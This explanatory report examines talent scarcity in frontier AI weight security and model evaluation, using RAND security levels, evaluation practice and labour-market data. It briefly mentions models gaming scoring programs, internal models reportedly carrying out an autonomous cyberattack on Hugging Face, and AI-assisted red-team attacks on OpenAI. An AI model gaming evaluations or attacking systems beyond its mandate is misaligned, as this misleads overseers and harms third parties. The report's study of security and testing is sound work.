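# Talent scarcity as a constraint on securing and evaluating frontier AI models

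## What securing and evaluating a frontier model involves, and who does it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies develop them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Specialists work to protect each model from theft and to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Whether a company or government can find people to do both well depends largely on the skills the work requires. Universities and ordinary employers teach some of these skills to large numbers of people, but others can be learned only by working for a few years at one of a few organisations.

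### Model weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so a thief who copies them avoids having to develop it. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and accumulated research that went into each. To use the stolen weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

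The developer also loses the control it has when it offers the model over the internet, where it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. It can do none of this to someone running a private copy, and it cannot get the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

Weights are easier to guard than the know-how behind them. The file runs to terabytes, so a large transfer is conspicuous, and few employees need to read all of it. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that research techniques sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The experts they consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Part of an AI company's security work therefore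 concerns its own staff.

### Security work

RAND grades a company's defences from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The tasks are similar in kind at every level but much more demanding at the higher ones.

Securing a model starts with controlling access to its weights. Security staff gather every copy onto a few monitored servers, require hardware keys at login and log each interaction. Under stricter regimes, researchers have no direct access to the weights. They send requests through a narrow software interface that runs the model and returns the results, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Some of the experts RAND interviewed held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or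 unworkable.

The data centre needs to be secured too. Guards control the doors and sweep the rooms for unauthorised devices. Engineers can also use hardware to limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes about eleven and a half days to transfer, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's interviewees disagreed about this measure as well. Some called it extremely useful, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They agreed far more on confidential computing, a technique that protects weights while the chips are using them, although it was not ready for production when RAND wrote in mid-2024.

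An AI company also runs software and hardware from outside suppliers, and an attacker who compromises a supplier can get in through its products. To guard against this, engineers keep an inventory of components and check cryptographic signatures that prove who built each one. RAND's advice for SL3 covers the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

Detection staff write rules that flag unusual behaviour in the logs, plant decoys that no honest user would open, and run insider-threat programmes to find employees who might steal or are being used by an outsider. RAND names insiders among the biggest risks for a company that has reached only SL2.

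Companies also pay people to attack their systems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that in September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a commercial AI model. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, noted that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. RAND's SL3 requires more extensive and regular testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code.

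Much of this is ordinary computer security. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, and most of it is industry good practice carried out thoroughly, such as prompt software updates, strong authentication and sensible permissions. Many thousands of engineers in banks, cloud providers and software firms already do this work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) drew on that wider pool when it recruited in 2026. In *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advert that closed in July, it told applicants that they need not be career security specialists. It wanted good engineers who think like attackers, and it promised to mentor them as they learned security. Other posts require more experience. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, asked for at least eight years of professional cloud experience from the engineer who would run its testing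 infrastructure.

Knowledge of the strongest attackers is scarcer. For SL3, RAND calls for a security team with experience of "advanced persistent threats", the well-resourced groups that stay inside a target's network for months. For SL4, it adds experience of dealing with intelligence agencies and the ability to find unreported software flaws. No course teaches this, so people learn it by defending something that such attackers wanted or by working for an intelligence service that carries out such attacks. There is also no agreed syllabus, since RAND's experts disagreed more at higher levels, and at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed even on the basic approach.

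### Evaluation work

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as how long people take to complete software tasks that the AI solves with 50 per cent probability. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

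Evaluators first need tasks on which to test a model. METR's 2026 job advert, *Task Development Engineer*, describes the work as devising difficult new problems, checking that each is solvable and correctly specified, and scoring attempts at them. Tasks quickly become less useful as models improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measure took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's updated suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

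The evaluator then has to get the model to show its full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A language model on its own only produces text, so engineers connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it run programs, read the results and try again. A poor scaffold makes a capable model look weak, and in a safety test, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. Tests of safeguards need more hostile elicitation. The team described in UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, another 2026 advert, builds automated attacks that try to make a model give help it should refuse.

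Timing humans on tasks is slow and expensive. In early 2025, METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* offered engineers $100 an hour plus bonuses to work through tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR chose them by their performance on a sample task. At that base rate, one attempt at a 24-hour task costs $2,400 and takes a skilled engineer three working days, and a reliable average needs more than one attempt per task.

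After the runs, people read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. METR wants staff who can spot bugs in transcripts, and it told applicants in its job posting *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* to expect to read a lot of them. The score alone doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, because a broken tool stopped it, or because it refused. It also doesn't show whether a model succeeded by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task.

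The last step is to judge whether the result means what it seems to, as several people have done with METR's time horizons. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because the suite held few very long tasks and the human times for those were often guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that METR had averaged only the successful human attempts. Counting the failed ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but changed the speed at which they double by less than 10 per cent in every variant of the analysis. Fithian questioned the original method's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight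 line with the logarithm of human time, so that every tenfold increase in time adds the same difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

Criticism of this sort requires statistics and the underlying data. Universities teach many people statistics and programming, and fewer people machine-learning research. UK AISI asks red-team applicants for a record of peer-reviewed publications, which in effect means doctoral-level training. The other skills come with practice, such as recognizing when a model is underperforming, which odd line in a transcript matters, and what a task leaves ambiguous. METR asks applicants to know the "patterns of successful and unsuccessful execution in frontier ML research".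 Much of that research happens inside the AI companies, so a large share of the people with this knowledge have worked there.

### Why few people combine the fields

UK AISI's two job adverts asked for different skills. For the security post, the institute wanted a strong software engineer and said it might take practical understanding of AI into account. For the red team, it wanted machine-learning researchers and treated security experience as a bonus. It didn't require expertise in both fields for either role, presumably because hardly anyone would have qualified.

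Security and machine learning have separate degrees, conferences and career ladders. The most experienced security people work in intelligence services and the most experienced machine learning people in AI companies' research groups, both of which are closed to outsiders. Even within security, no one is an expert in everything. When RAND asked its experts to estimate how feasible each type of attack on model weights would be, most commented on only a minority of the attacks.

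To test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an evaluator needs to know which laboratory steps beginners fail at and be able to tell a workable protocol from one that only sounds plausible. People develop that judgement through years of laboratory work, which gives them little reason to learn how to elicit a language model's best answer. Organisations usually solve this by putting specialists from both fields on one team, which works if at least one member understands enough of each field to notice when the others misunderstand each other.

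### Who employs them

Weight security falls naturally to the AI companies, since they hold the weights. They also test their own models before release, and METR reports that several leading companies are building internal evaluation teams. OpenAI, which runs a bug-hunting programme and publishes evaluations, employs people in both security and evaluation.

Government institutes test models on the public's behalf. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. Its staff come from companies, universities and non-profits, and its interim director comes from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

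Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test models. METR is the best-known non-profit among them. Others are commercial, such as Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on model weights and is one of the few people with a public record in both AI and security. These organisations need their own security engineers. METR says in *Security Engineer* that it needs them because it depends on the trust of AI companies and governments, and because the confidential information it handles is becoming more valuable to attackers.

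Audit firms are the newest and least settled kind of employer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Because an audit examines the company, the auditor may need to read governance records, interview staff and check how the company protects its weights, and may use model evaluations as one kind of evidence among several. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest subcontracting or consortia where a single firm lacks the range. One of their co-authors works at UL Solutions, a long-established product testing and certification company, and similar firms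 could plausibly enter the field. In January 2026 the paper proposed an accreditation scheme for auditors as a future step.

Demand for outside checks rose sharply during 2026. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July that its own models had carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Illinois passed a law requiring independent audits of large developers, the EU AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and in September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to hiring outside auditors. Companies, regulators and auditors are now recruiting for much the same skills.

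## Need, vacancy and shortage: what a "talent gap" can mean

Several employers can look for the same skills even when enough people have them. People who discuss a "talent gap" tend to conflate need, vacancy and shortage. Need is the number of staff someone judges a task to require, whether or not anyone would pay for them. A vacancy is a funded post that is open and unfilled. A shortage exists when, at the going pay, employers want more people than are willing and able to take the work.

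Suppose a country has 100 people working as model evaluators. A panel of experts concludes that testing every frontier model properly would take 200. Employers have money for only 120 posts, so 20 stand empty. Eight of those opened when people resigned last month, and qualified candidates are already interviewing for them. Seven are at a government institute that offers $150,000 for work that pays $250,000 elsewhere. The other five offer $250,000 and have had no qualified applicant in six months. The country needs 100 more evaluators, has 20 vacancies, and has a shortage of five.

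These numbers can change independently. If the panel raises its estimate to 300, the gap between the need and the number of evaluators employed doubles, although no employer has done anything. If the employers cancel all 20 empty posts, the vacancies and the shortage both disappear, but the models are no better tested. The remedies also differ. Training more evaluators would help fill the five posts, but filling the seven at the institute requires a higher salary, and the 80 that exist only in the panel's estimate need funding.

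A shortage can be small only because few posts are funded. Suppose nobody qualified wants such a job except the eight candidates already interviewing. If the government funded those 80 posts at $250,000 each, the shortage would rise from five to 85. An unfunded need is weak evidence either that qualified people exist or that they don't.

### Pay as the test

Many Americans in the 1950s believed that their country had too few engineers and scientists. In a study for RAND, *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, the economists Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked whether there was a shortage and in what sense one can exist.

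Blank and Stigler (1957), in *A General View of the Technological Professions* and the chapters that followed it, used pay to judge whether a profession was short of people. They define a shortage as the number of people available growing more slowly than the number employers want at the salaries of the recent past. Employers then bid against one another and salaries rise. If engineers are in short supply, their earnings should therefore rise faster than earnings in comparable jobs, so a general rise in pay is not evidence of a shortage.

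In the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, the economist Murray Rothbard summarised research showing that engineers' salaries since 1939 had not risen as a shortage would require. Over eighty years, the number of chemists and engineers had also grown more than 17 times as much as the labour force as a whole. Rothbard thought this growth hardly suggested a shortage, but it is weak evidence because demand for engineers could have grown even faster. The salary comparison is stronger evidence, provided that the comparison group is fair and the data include bonuses and shares.

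### Why a shortage can last

In the textbook account, pay rises until a shortage disappears. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how a shortage could persist for years when demand keeps growing while pay is still catching up.

The argument needs only a little algebra. Let demand grow by g posts a year. Employers raise pay by k dollars a year for each post they cannot fill. Each extra dollar of pay closes unfilled posts from both sides, since employers drop d posts that they no longer think worth the money and s more people come forward to do the work. If X posts are unfilled, pay rises by kX dollars over the year and closes k(d + s)X of them, while growth adds g. So, each year:

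change in X = g − k(d + s)X

While X is small, growth adds more unfilled posts than rising pay closes, and X climbs. The higher it climbs, the faster pay rises and the more posts that closes. X stops changing when the two are equal:

X = g / [k(d + s)]

If demand grows by 200 posts a year, employers raise pay by $100 a year for each unfilled post, and every $1,000 of extra pay closes four posts, then k(d + s) is 100 × 0.004 = 0.4, and the shortage settles at 200 / 0.4 = 500 unfilled posts. At that point, pay rises by 500 × $100 = $50,000 a year but stays $125,000 below the level that would fill every post. A market that starts with no unfilled posts has about 165 after one year, 275 after two and 430 after five.

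No real market could keep up raises of that size for long, so the model suits a boom lasting a few years. It also assumes that only pay changes supply. If 150 newly trained people enter the field each year regardless of pay, higher pay has to attract people for only the remaining 50 new posts, and the shortage settles at 125.

Arrow's *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (1958) proves the result for many linked markets at once, in which one kind of specialist can partly replace another. Arrow found that pay rises in every linked market, including those where demand has not grown, so a hiring boom at AI companies could raise what a bank pays its cloud security engineers. Pay also stays below the market-clearing level for as long as demand keeps growing. The rate at which pay eventually rises depends on supply and demand, not on how quickly employers react.

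The last finding shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose employers in the example react ten times as strongly, adding $1,000 a year for each unfilled post. Unfilled posts fall from 500 to 50, yet pay still climbs by $50,000 a year. Blank and Stigler would see the same shortage in both cases, because they define it as demand growing faster than supply at past salaries. Arrow would see a much smaller one in the second case, because he counts posts that firms cannot fill at the wage they currently pay, the sense of "shortage" given above. Rapidly rising pay is thus good evidence that demand is growing faster than supply, but it is not a reliable guide to how many posts are empty.

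The two sides also interpreted the post-war market for engineers differently. Arrow wrote of an "observed shortage" over most of the period and thought the model explained some aspects of it.

Employers have good reasons to react slowly. They need time to notice that an offer is too low, and a higher offer to a newcomer usually means raises for colleagues. An evaluator with 50 engineers on $300,000 each might have to offer $320,000 to attract one more. If it pays everyone alike, the extra engineer costs $320,000 in salary and $1 million in raises, so the organisation may want that engineer and still leave the post empty. Where fixed pay scales stop a government from responding at all, k is zero, and in the model the shortage grows by the full 200 posts every year.

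### The cybersecurity workforce gap

The best-known claim about a shortage of security staff comes from ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals. ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) put the worldwide gap at 4,763,963 people, which is 19.1 per cent more than a year earlier and the last figure in the series.

To produce it, ISC2 and the research firm Forrester surveyed 15,852 practitioners and managers in the spring of 2024. For the United States, ISC2 took the answers about how many security staff organisations employ and scaled them up with official counts of businesses of each size. It combined the result with outside estimates, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of security analysts, and with the trend from earlier years. The American estimate then served as the baseline for other countries, most of which had no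 reliable figures of their own. The gap itself is a subtraction covering the next 12 months:

gap = (staff organisations want − staff they have) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

ISC2 explained that its gap figure compares the staff that organisations require "to properly secure themselves" with the people available, and is not an estimate of job openings. ISC2 added that hiring freezes and layoffs do not change the gap, because an organisation's need stays the same whether or not it has the money to hire.

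A layoff can increase the estimate even though the employer wants fewer people. Suppose a company has 100 security staff, who believe it should have 120. If it dismisses ten of them and the rest still think 120 is right, the first bracket of the formula rises from 20 to 30.

In 2024 the gap in security staff seems to have widened while many employers were cutting back. The gap grew by 19.1 per cent while the estimated workforce grew by 0.1 per cent, and in North America the workforce shrank by 2.7 per cent. A quarter of respondents reported layoffs in their security departments and 37 per cent reported budget cuts. Respondents named lack of budget as the main cause of their staff shortages, whereas in 2023 they had most often blamed an inability to find the right people. Economists would expect employers facing a shortage to bid for staff rather than lay them off.

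The survey has other weaknesses as a measure of demand. A quarter of the respondents had no influence over hiring, so they were in effect judging how many colleagues they ought to have. ISC2 also has an interest in the profession's growth because it certifies people for it, though it published its method. The gap of 4.8 million includes China and India but the estimated workforce of 5.5 million does not, so the two figures don't show that the profession must grow by 87 per cent.

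ISC2 can fairly reply that need matters. In its 2024 survey, 22 per cent of respondents whose organisations had critical or significant skills gaps reported a serious breach in the past year, compared with 17 per cent of all who answered the question. This is far from proof that skills gaps cause breaches, since a breach may itself alert staff to what their team lacks. Still, an organisation with too few defenders is exposed whether the cause is a shortage of candidates or a lack of budget. The critics' objection holds only against reading the gap as millions of vacancies.

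The next edition, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), dropped the estimate. ISC2 said this was because respondents in 2024 and 2025 had rated the need for critical skills above the need for more people. Of the 16,029 people surveyed, 34 per cent said their organisation had the right number of security staff, up from 30 per cent, and 4 per cent said it had too many. The share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44 to 59 per cent.

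The answers about causes come closest to separating a shortage from a lack of money. Thirty per cent said their organisation could not find people with the skills it needed, 29 per cent said it lacked the budget to hire enough people, and another 10 per cent said it could find the right people but could not afford them. Only the first answer suggests a shortage, and some of those employers may have been offering too little pay. The European Commission's *Employment and Social Developments in Europe (ESDE) 2023* (2023) lists unwillingness or inability to pay competitive wages among the causes of hiring difficulty, along with poor recruitment and poor management. It concludes that the available methods yield no single reliable estimate of the size of labour shortages.

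In a survey by ISC2 (2026), 62 per cent of respondents did not believe that AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, and 26 per cent believed it had. Respondents split almost evenly on whether they now did less hands-on work, more or about the same. In October, ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, said that hiring needs where AI and security meet remained uncertain (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*). ISC2 had just formed a coalition to help employers describe these jobs, which Beale said a bank and a hospital would still describe very differently. Such differences make it difficult to count how many more people are needed in these jobs.

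### Job advertisements and the trouble with beginners

Job advertisements are a closer measure of vacancies, because an employer that places one usually has money for the post. The staffing firm CyberSN counts US advertisements, with duplicates removed. Its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) found 235,786 security postings in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) contrasts that fall with common claims of scarcity.

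The fall looks smaller over a longer period because 2025 was an unusually busy year. Postings from January to September numbered 273,498 in 2023, 244,911 in 2024 and 320,210 in 2025, so the 2026 total is only about 4 per cent below that of 2024. Even so, postings are below their level of three years earlier, so demand does not appear to be growing faster than supply. In Arrow and Capron's model, g for ordinary security work may be near zero or negative, and any shortage from earlier years should be shrinking.

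The number of vacancies depends on how long posts stay open as well as how many are advertised. American employers placed about 26,000 advertisements a month in 2026. If the average post takes two months to fill, about 52,000 are open at any moment, and if it takes four months, about 105,000 are. If postings fell but searches took longer, the number of vacancies could stay the same.

Even with that uncertainty, the count makes some claims look implausible. The Deccan Chronicle's *Cyber Talent Gap Widens as Hybrid Skill Demand Outpaces Supply* (2026) reported the consultancy Accenture's finding that 46 per cent of cybersecurity positions were vacant. Applied to ISC2's estimate of the workforce, that would mean about 4.7 million empty posts, nearly twenty times the number of advertisements that American employers placed in nine months. The share is also close to the 46.6 per cent obtained by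 dividing ISC2's 2024 gap by the sum of the gap and the workforce. The match is what one would see if someone had relabelled a need as vacancies, though it doesn't prove where Accenture's number came from.

Beginners have particular reason to doubt a gap of millions. Entry-level jobs made up 9.5 per cent of the postings CyberSN counted, and 7.3 per cent of those in defence, the largest category. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) described an AI Workforce Consortium study of the G7 economies, in which senior-titled security roles grew by 65 per cent and junior ones by 5.9 per cent. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 28 per cent of respondents had considered changing careers because of the security job market, and 16 per cent regretted entering the field.

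The consortium's study and CyberSN's count are hard to reconcile on the size of the market. The consortium found that 28.5 per cent of security postings across the G7 ask for AI skills, while CyberSN found AI or machine-learning terms in 14.6 per cent of American postings. The countries and definitions differ, so neither percentage deserves much weight. But both sources show employers offering few junior posts. So does SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a security training organisation's survey of 947 people, which has a chapter on the dominance of senior hiring. However, advertisements for heads of security fell especially sharply, according to Coker's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026).

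The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Insights on Entry-Level Cyber Workforce Preparedness* reports that employers struggle to find candidates who combine technical knowledge with real-world experience. The applicants and the employers can both be right if there are more beginners than junior posts and fewer experienced people than senior posts. A single worldwide figure cannot show this. In ISC2's formula, a million new graduates would reduce the gap by a million, even though they would not help a company looking for someone with ten years' experience of defending against foreign intelligence services.

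### Signs of a shortage in AI security and evaluation

Securing and testing frontier models takes a small number of people, many of them experienced, so the general security job market is weak evidence of whether such people are scarce. Relative pay, how long funded posts stay open, and what employers require of applicants would help show whether they are.

For a talent gap to count as a shortage, pay has to rise faster than in comparable jobs. For security staff in general, the evidence suggests that employers aren't bidding pay up sharply. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20 per cent of respondents had received no raise in the past year and 57 per cent had received one of between 1 and 9 per cent. For people who protect model weights, the useful comparison is with equally experienced engineers at cloud providers, and for evaluators it is with machine-learning researchers who don't test for dangerous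 abilities. A steep rise in pay across all AI work would show that AI skills are scarce, but not that evaluators are scarcer than other researchers.

An unfilled post is evidence of a shortage only if the employer has the money to fill it, has searched for longer than such jobs normally take to fill, and offers the going rate. For example, an unfilled post at METR would not be evidence of a shortage if METR offered less than AI companies pay for the same skills.

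When employers can't get the people they want, they also change what they ask for. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe how employers rewrite job descriptions, retrain technicians to do some of the work, or accept less qualified staff. UK AISI's 2026 advert for a security engineer, which did not require a career in security and promised mentoring, could be an example. It could equally reflect a sensible view that good engineers learn security quickly. If earlier adverts for the same post set higher requirements for the same duties, that would be evidence for the first explanation.

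Each sign has an innocent explanation, so it helps to read them together:

| Relative pay | Funded posts at the going rate | Requirements | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Open for many months | Falling | A shortage that pay has not caught up with |
| Rising | Filled quickly | Steady | Demand is outrunning supply, but pay is keeping up |
| Flat | Filled quickly | Steady or rising | No shortage, though needs may go unfunded |
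| Flat | Open for many months | Steady | Pay is stuck, or employers are waiting for an ideal candidate |

In a market this small, a few hires can leave one employer short of staff. If five experienced evaluators leave one institute for one company, the institute may be unable to fill their posts, even though the number of evaluators in the world stays the same. Average pay and average time to hire mean little when they are based on a few dozen posts, so the evidence has to come largely from what individual employers offered, how long they searched, and whom they hired.

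## Security staff at AI companies and at outside evaluators

The number of security staff an AI company needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation. For each class, it set a security level and listed the measures it estimated to be the minimum needed to stop those attackers. It based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

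### The five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same attacker classes when they extended the scale to research secrets in 2026. The budgets in the table below are upper limits, and the last column shows the security team specified in RAND's 2024 benchmark.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacking team | Time | Budget | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Basic ability to respond to incidents |
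| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Qualified responders on call at all hours, in-house or external |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger, at least one with hands-on experience of state-level attackers |
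| SL4 | Leading state institutions running a standard operation | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | About 100 people, at least ten with such experience |
| SL5 | The most capable states pursuing a top priority | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | As SL4, plus a dedicated team hunting for unknown flaws |

RAND's attacker budgets understate the resources of the strongest attackers because they cover only one operation. An intelligence service has already paid for its tools and its stock of undisclosed software flaws, and it can reuse them. RAND estimates that the top states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year. The budgets also predate the AI agents that now do part of an attacker's work, so one person with $10,000 may achieve more than RAND assumed.

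SL3 covers both an outside gang of about ten professionals and an employee, perhaps a senior researcher, who has much less money and skill but already has access. RAND grouped these threats because it judged that robust defences against either require a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

RAND claims less for the higher levels. It says an SL3 system can "likely" stop its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' policies for handling dangerous models, points out that "likely" has no probability attached. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 and mean quite different odds.

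### What the higher levels demand in people

RAND's staffing numbers for defenders rise much more slowly than those for attackers. SL3 requires a security staff of two dozen or 5 per cent of employees, whichever is larger, so the percentage applies once a company has more than 480 employees. A company of 1,000 needs 50 security staff, and one of 5,000 needs 250. Each level includes the requirements of those below it, so a company with more than 2,000 employees already meets SL4's figure of about 100 if it meets SL3. It would, however, need at least ten people with experience of state-level attackers, up from one, and between them they must have worked in both offence and defence.

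SL2 is the first level to require round-the-clock cover, but the team need only be on call and may belong to a contractor. This is less demanding than keeping one analyst at a desk at all hours, which takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

From SL3 up, people have to do more of the work by hand. Security staff read samples of the traffic between researchers and the weights and review sensitive actions in advance. Guards sweep the premises for intruders, perhaps every hour. Researchers also lose tools they use now. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) does not meet SL3 because it gives users the full weights.

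Outside software becomes a serious problem at SL4, where only trusted programs may run on devices with access. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. A company would have to either put very significant effort into securing them or write its own replacements. At SL5, all software must come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community.

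Writing replacements for outside software packages takes many engineers, and the new code may be less safe at first. Users of a popular package have had years to find its flaws, and a new one hasn't had that scrutiny. Every engineer who joins the project could also plant a flaw on purpose, so hiring can reduce the danger from outside suppliers while increasing the danger from insiders.

Vetting also becomes stricter. At SL3 the company runs background checks on all employees and screens those with access to the weights every six months. At SL4, people with direct access go through a programme similar to the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence, and nobody may work on the system alone.

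In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that US clearance procedures are too slow for the AI industry, which relies heavily on engineers who are not US citizens. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, whose roughly 40 members come from across the industry and want American companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028.

Some of the equipment for SL5 did not exist when RAND wrote. RAND recommended a device that would hold the weights in a tamper-proof case and run the model, with no way to release the weights. The organisations that issue the internet's security certificates guard their master keys in a similar way, but a frontier model is far larger than a key and is spread over many chips that must exchange data quickly. RAND knew of no working version for AI. It concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, that the most advanced measures might take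 around five years to develop and deploy, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

### Where companies stand

Companies' current security levels are known only from outsiders' estimates. In 2024, RAND judged that frontier AI companies had not yet fully carried out its most urgent recommendations, such as centralising the weights and cutting access to them, but thought most of these recommendations feasible within about a year if companies gave them priority. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk given in early 2025, Lahav and Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, said that companies had still not done enough about many of the weaknesses it described. Their example was a critical flaw that Meta had just announced in its Llama Stack software. The flaw let attackers run code on the server that stored the weights.

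In the most specific estimate, from May 2025, Thiergart placed most frontier companies at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some companies far lower. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and said that the levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". Thiergart works with the companies' security teams, but the estimate is not based on published data and is now eighteen months old.

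According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one company promises in its policy to provide protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for each type of misuse it tracks. This is a modest target for a model that could help someone do serious harm. RAND did not design SL2 with insider threats in mind, and meeting it requires none of the scarcest specialists, since a contractor on call would satisfy the staffing requirement.

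Break-ins are poor evidence of a company's RAND security level, because the levels describe how well a company protects its model weights, and an intruder elsewhere in its network may be far from reaching them. The three Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI in September 2026 were a much smaller team than the ten professionals SL3 should keep out, but their break-in alone doesn't show that OpenAI was below SL3.

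Figures for security staff are even harder to find. To check a company against SL3, an outsider would need its total headcount, the size of its security team and the number of people on that team who have dealt with state-level attackers. A company can promise to match SL2 without publishing any of these. Even a published total for "security" could include office guards and people who protect customers' accounts as well as those who guard the weights. Without figures for pay and for how long posts stay open, claims that companies cannot find the security staff they need are based mostly on the judgement of people close to the field.

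### Does a lack of talent hold companies back?

The argument that talent is the limit is strongest at SL4. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all tried to reach that level, they would need at least 40 people with hands-on experience of state-level attackers, and would compete for them with cloud providers, banks, defence firms and governments.

Published cases are a poor substitute for that experience. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also met senior security experts who were unfamiliar with some of the tools that states use or thought them impossible. Nevo gave the example of a researcher called van Eck, who showed in 1985 that an eavesdropper could work out what a computer was processing from the radiation it gave off. Several states had been using the technique since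 the Second World War, and for four decades private defenders could not guard against it because they had never heard of it.

Much of what today's intelligence officers know is presumably secret in the same way. A company that hires one gains that person's judgement, but they may not be free to explain the reasons for it to colleagues, so the skill spreads slowly even after a successful hire.

A company might be able to borrow such people instead. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, suggested widening AI developers' access to the US government's vetting programmes and its penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. That would reduce the number of specialists each company has to employ, but it would not increase the number in the country, and any time government testers spent at AI companies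 would be taken from their other work.

One reason to doubt that talent is the main obstacle is that AI companies can afford to outbid almost anyone for a team of this size. If each of the 100 people in an SL4 team cost $1 million a year, the total would be $100 million, about half of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. It would also be at most 0.05% of the $200 billion to $300 billion at which Lahav expected investors to value OpenAI in early 2025. One company could therefore almost certainly hire the ten experienced people it needs, but hiring them from its rivals would not make the industry as a whole safer.

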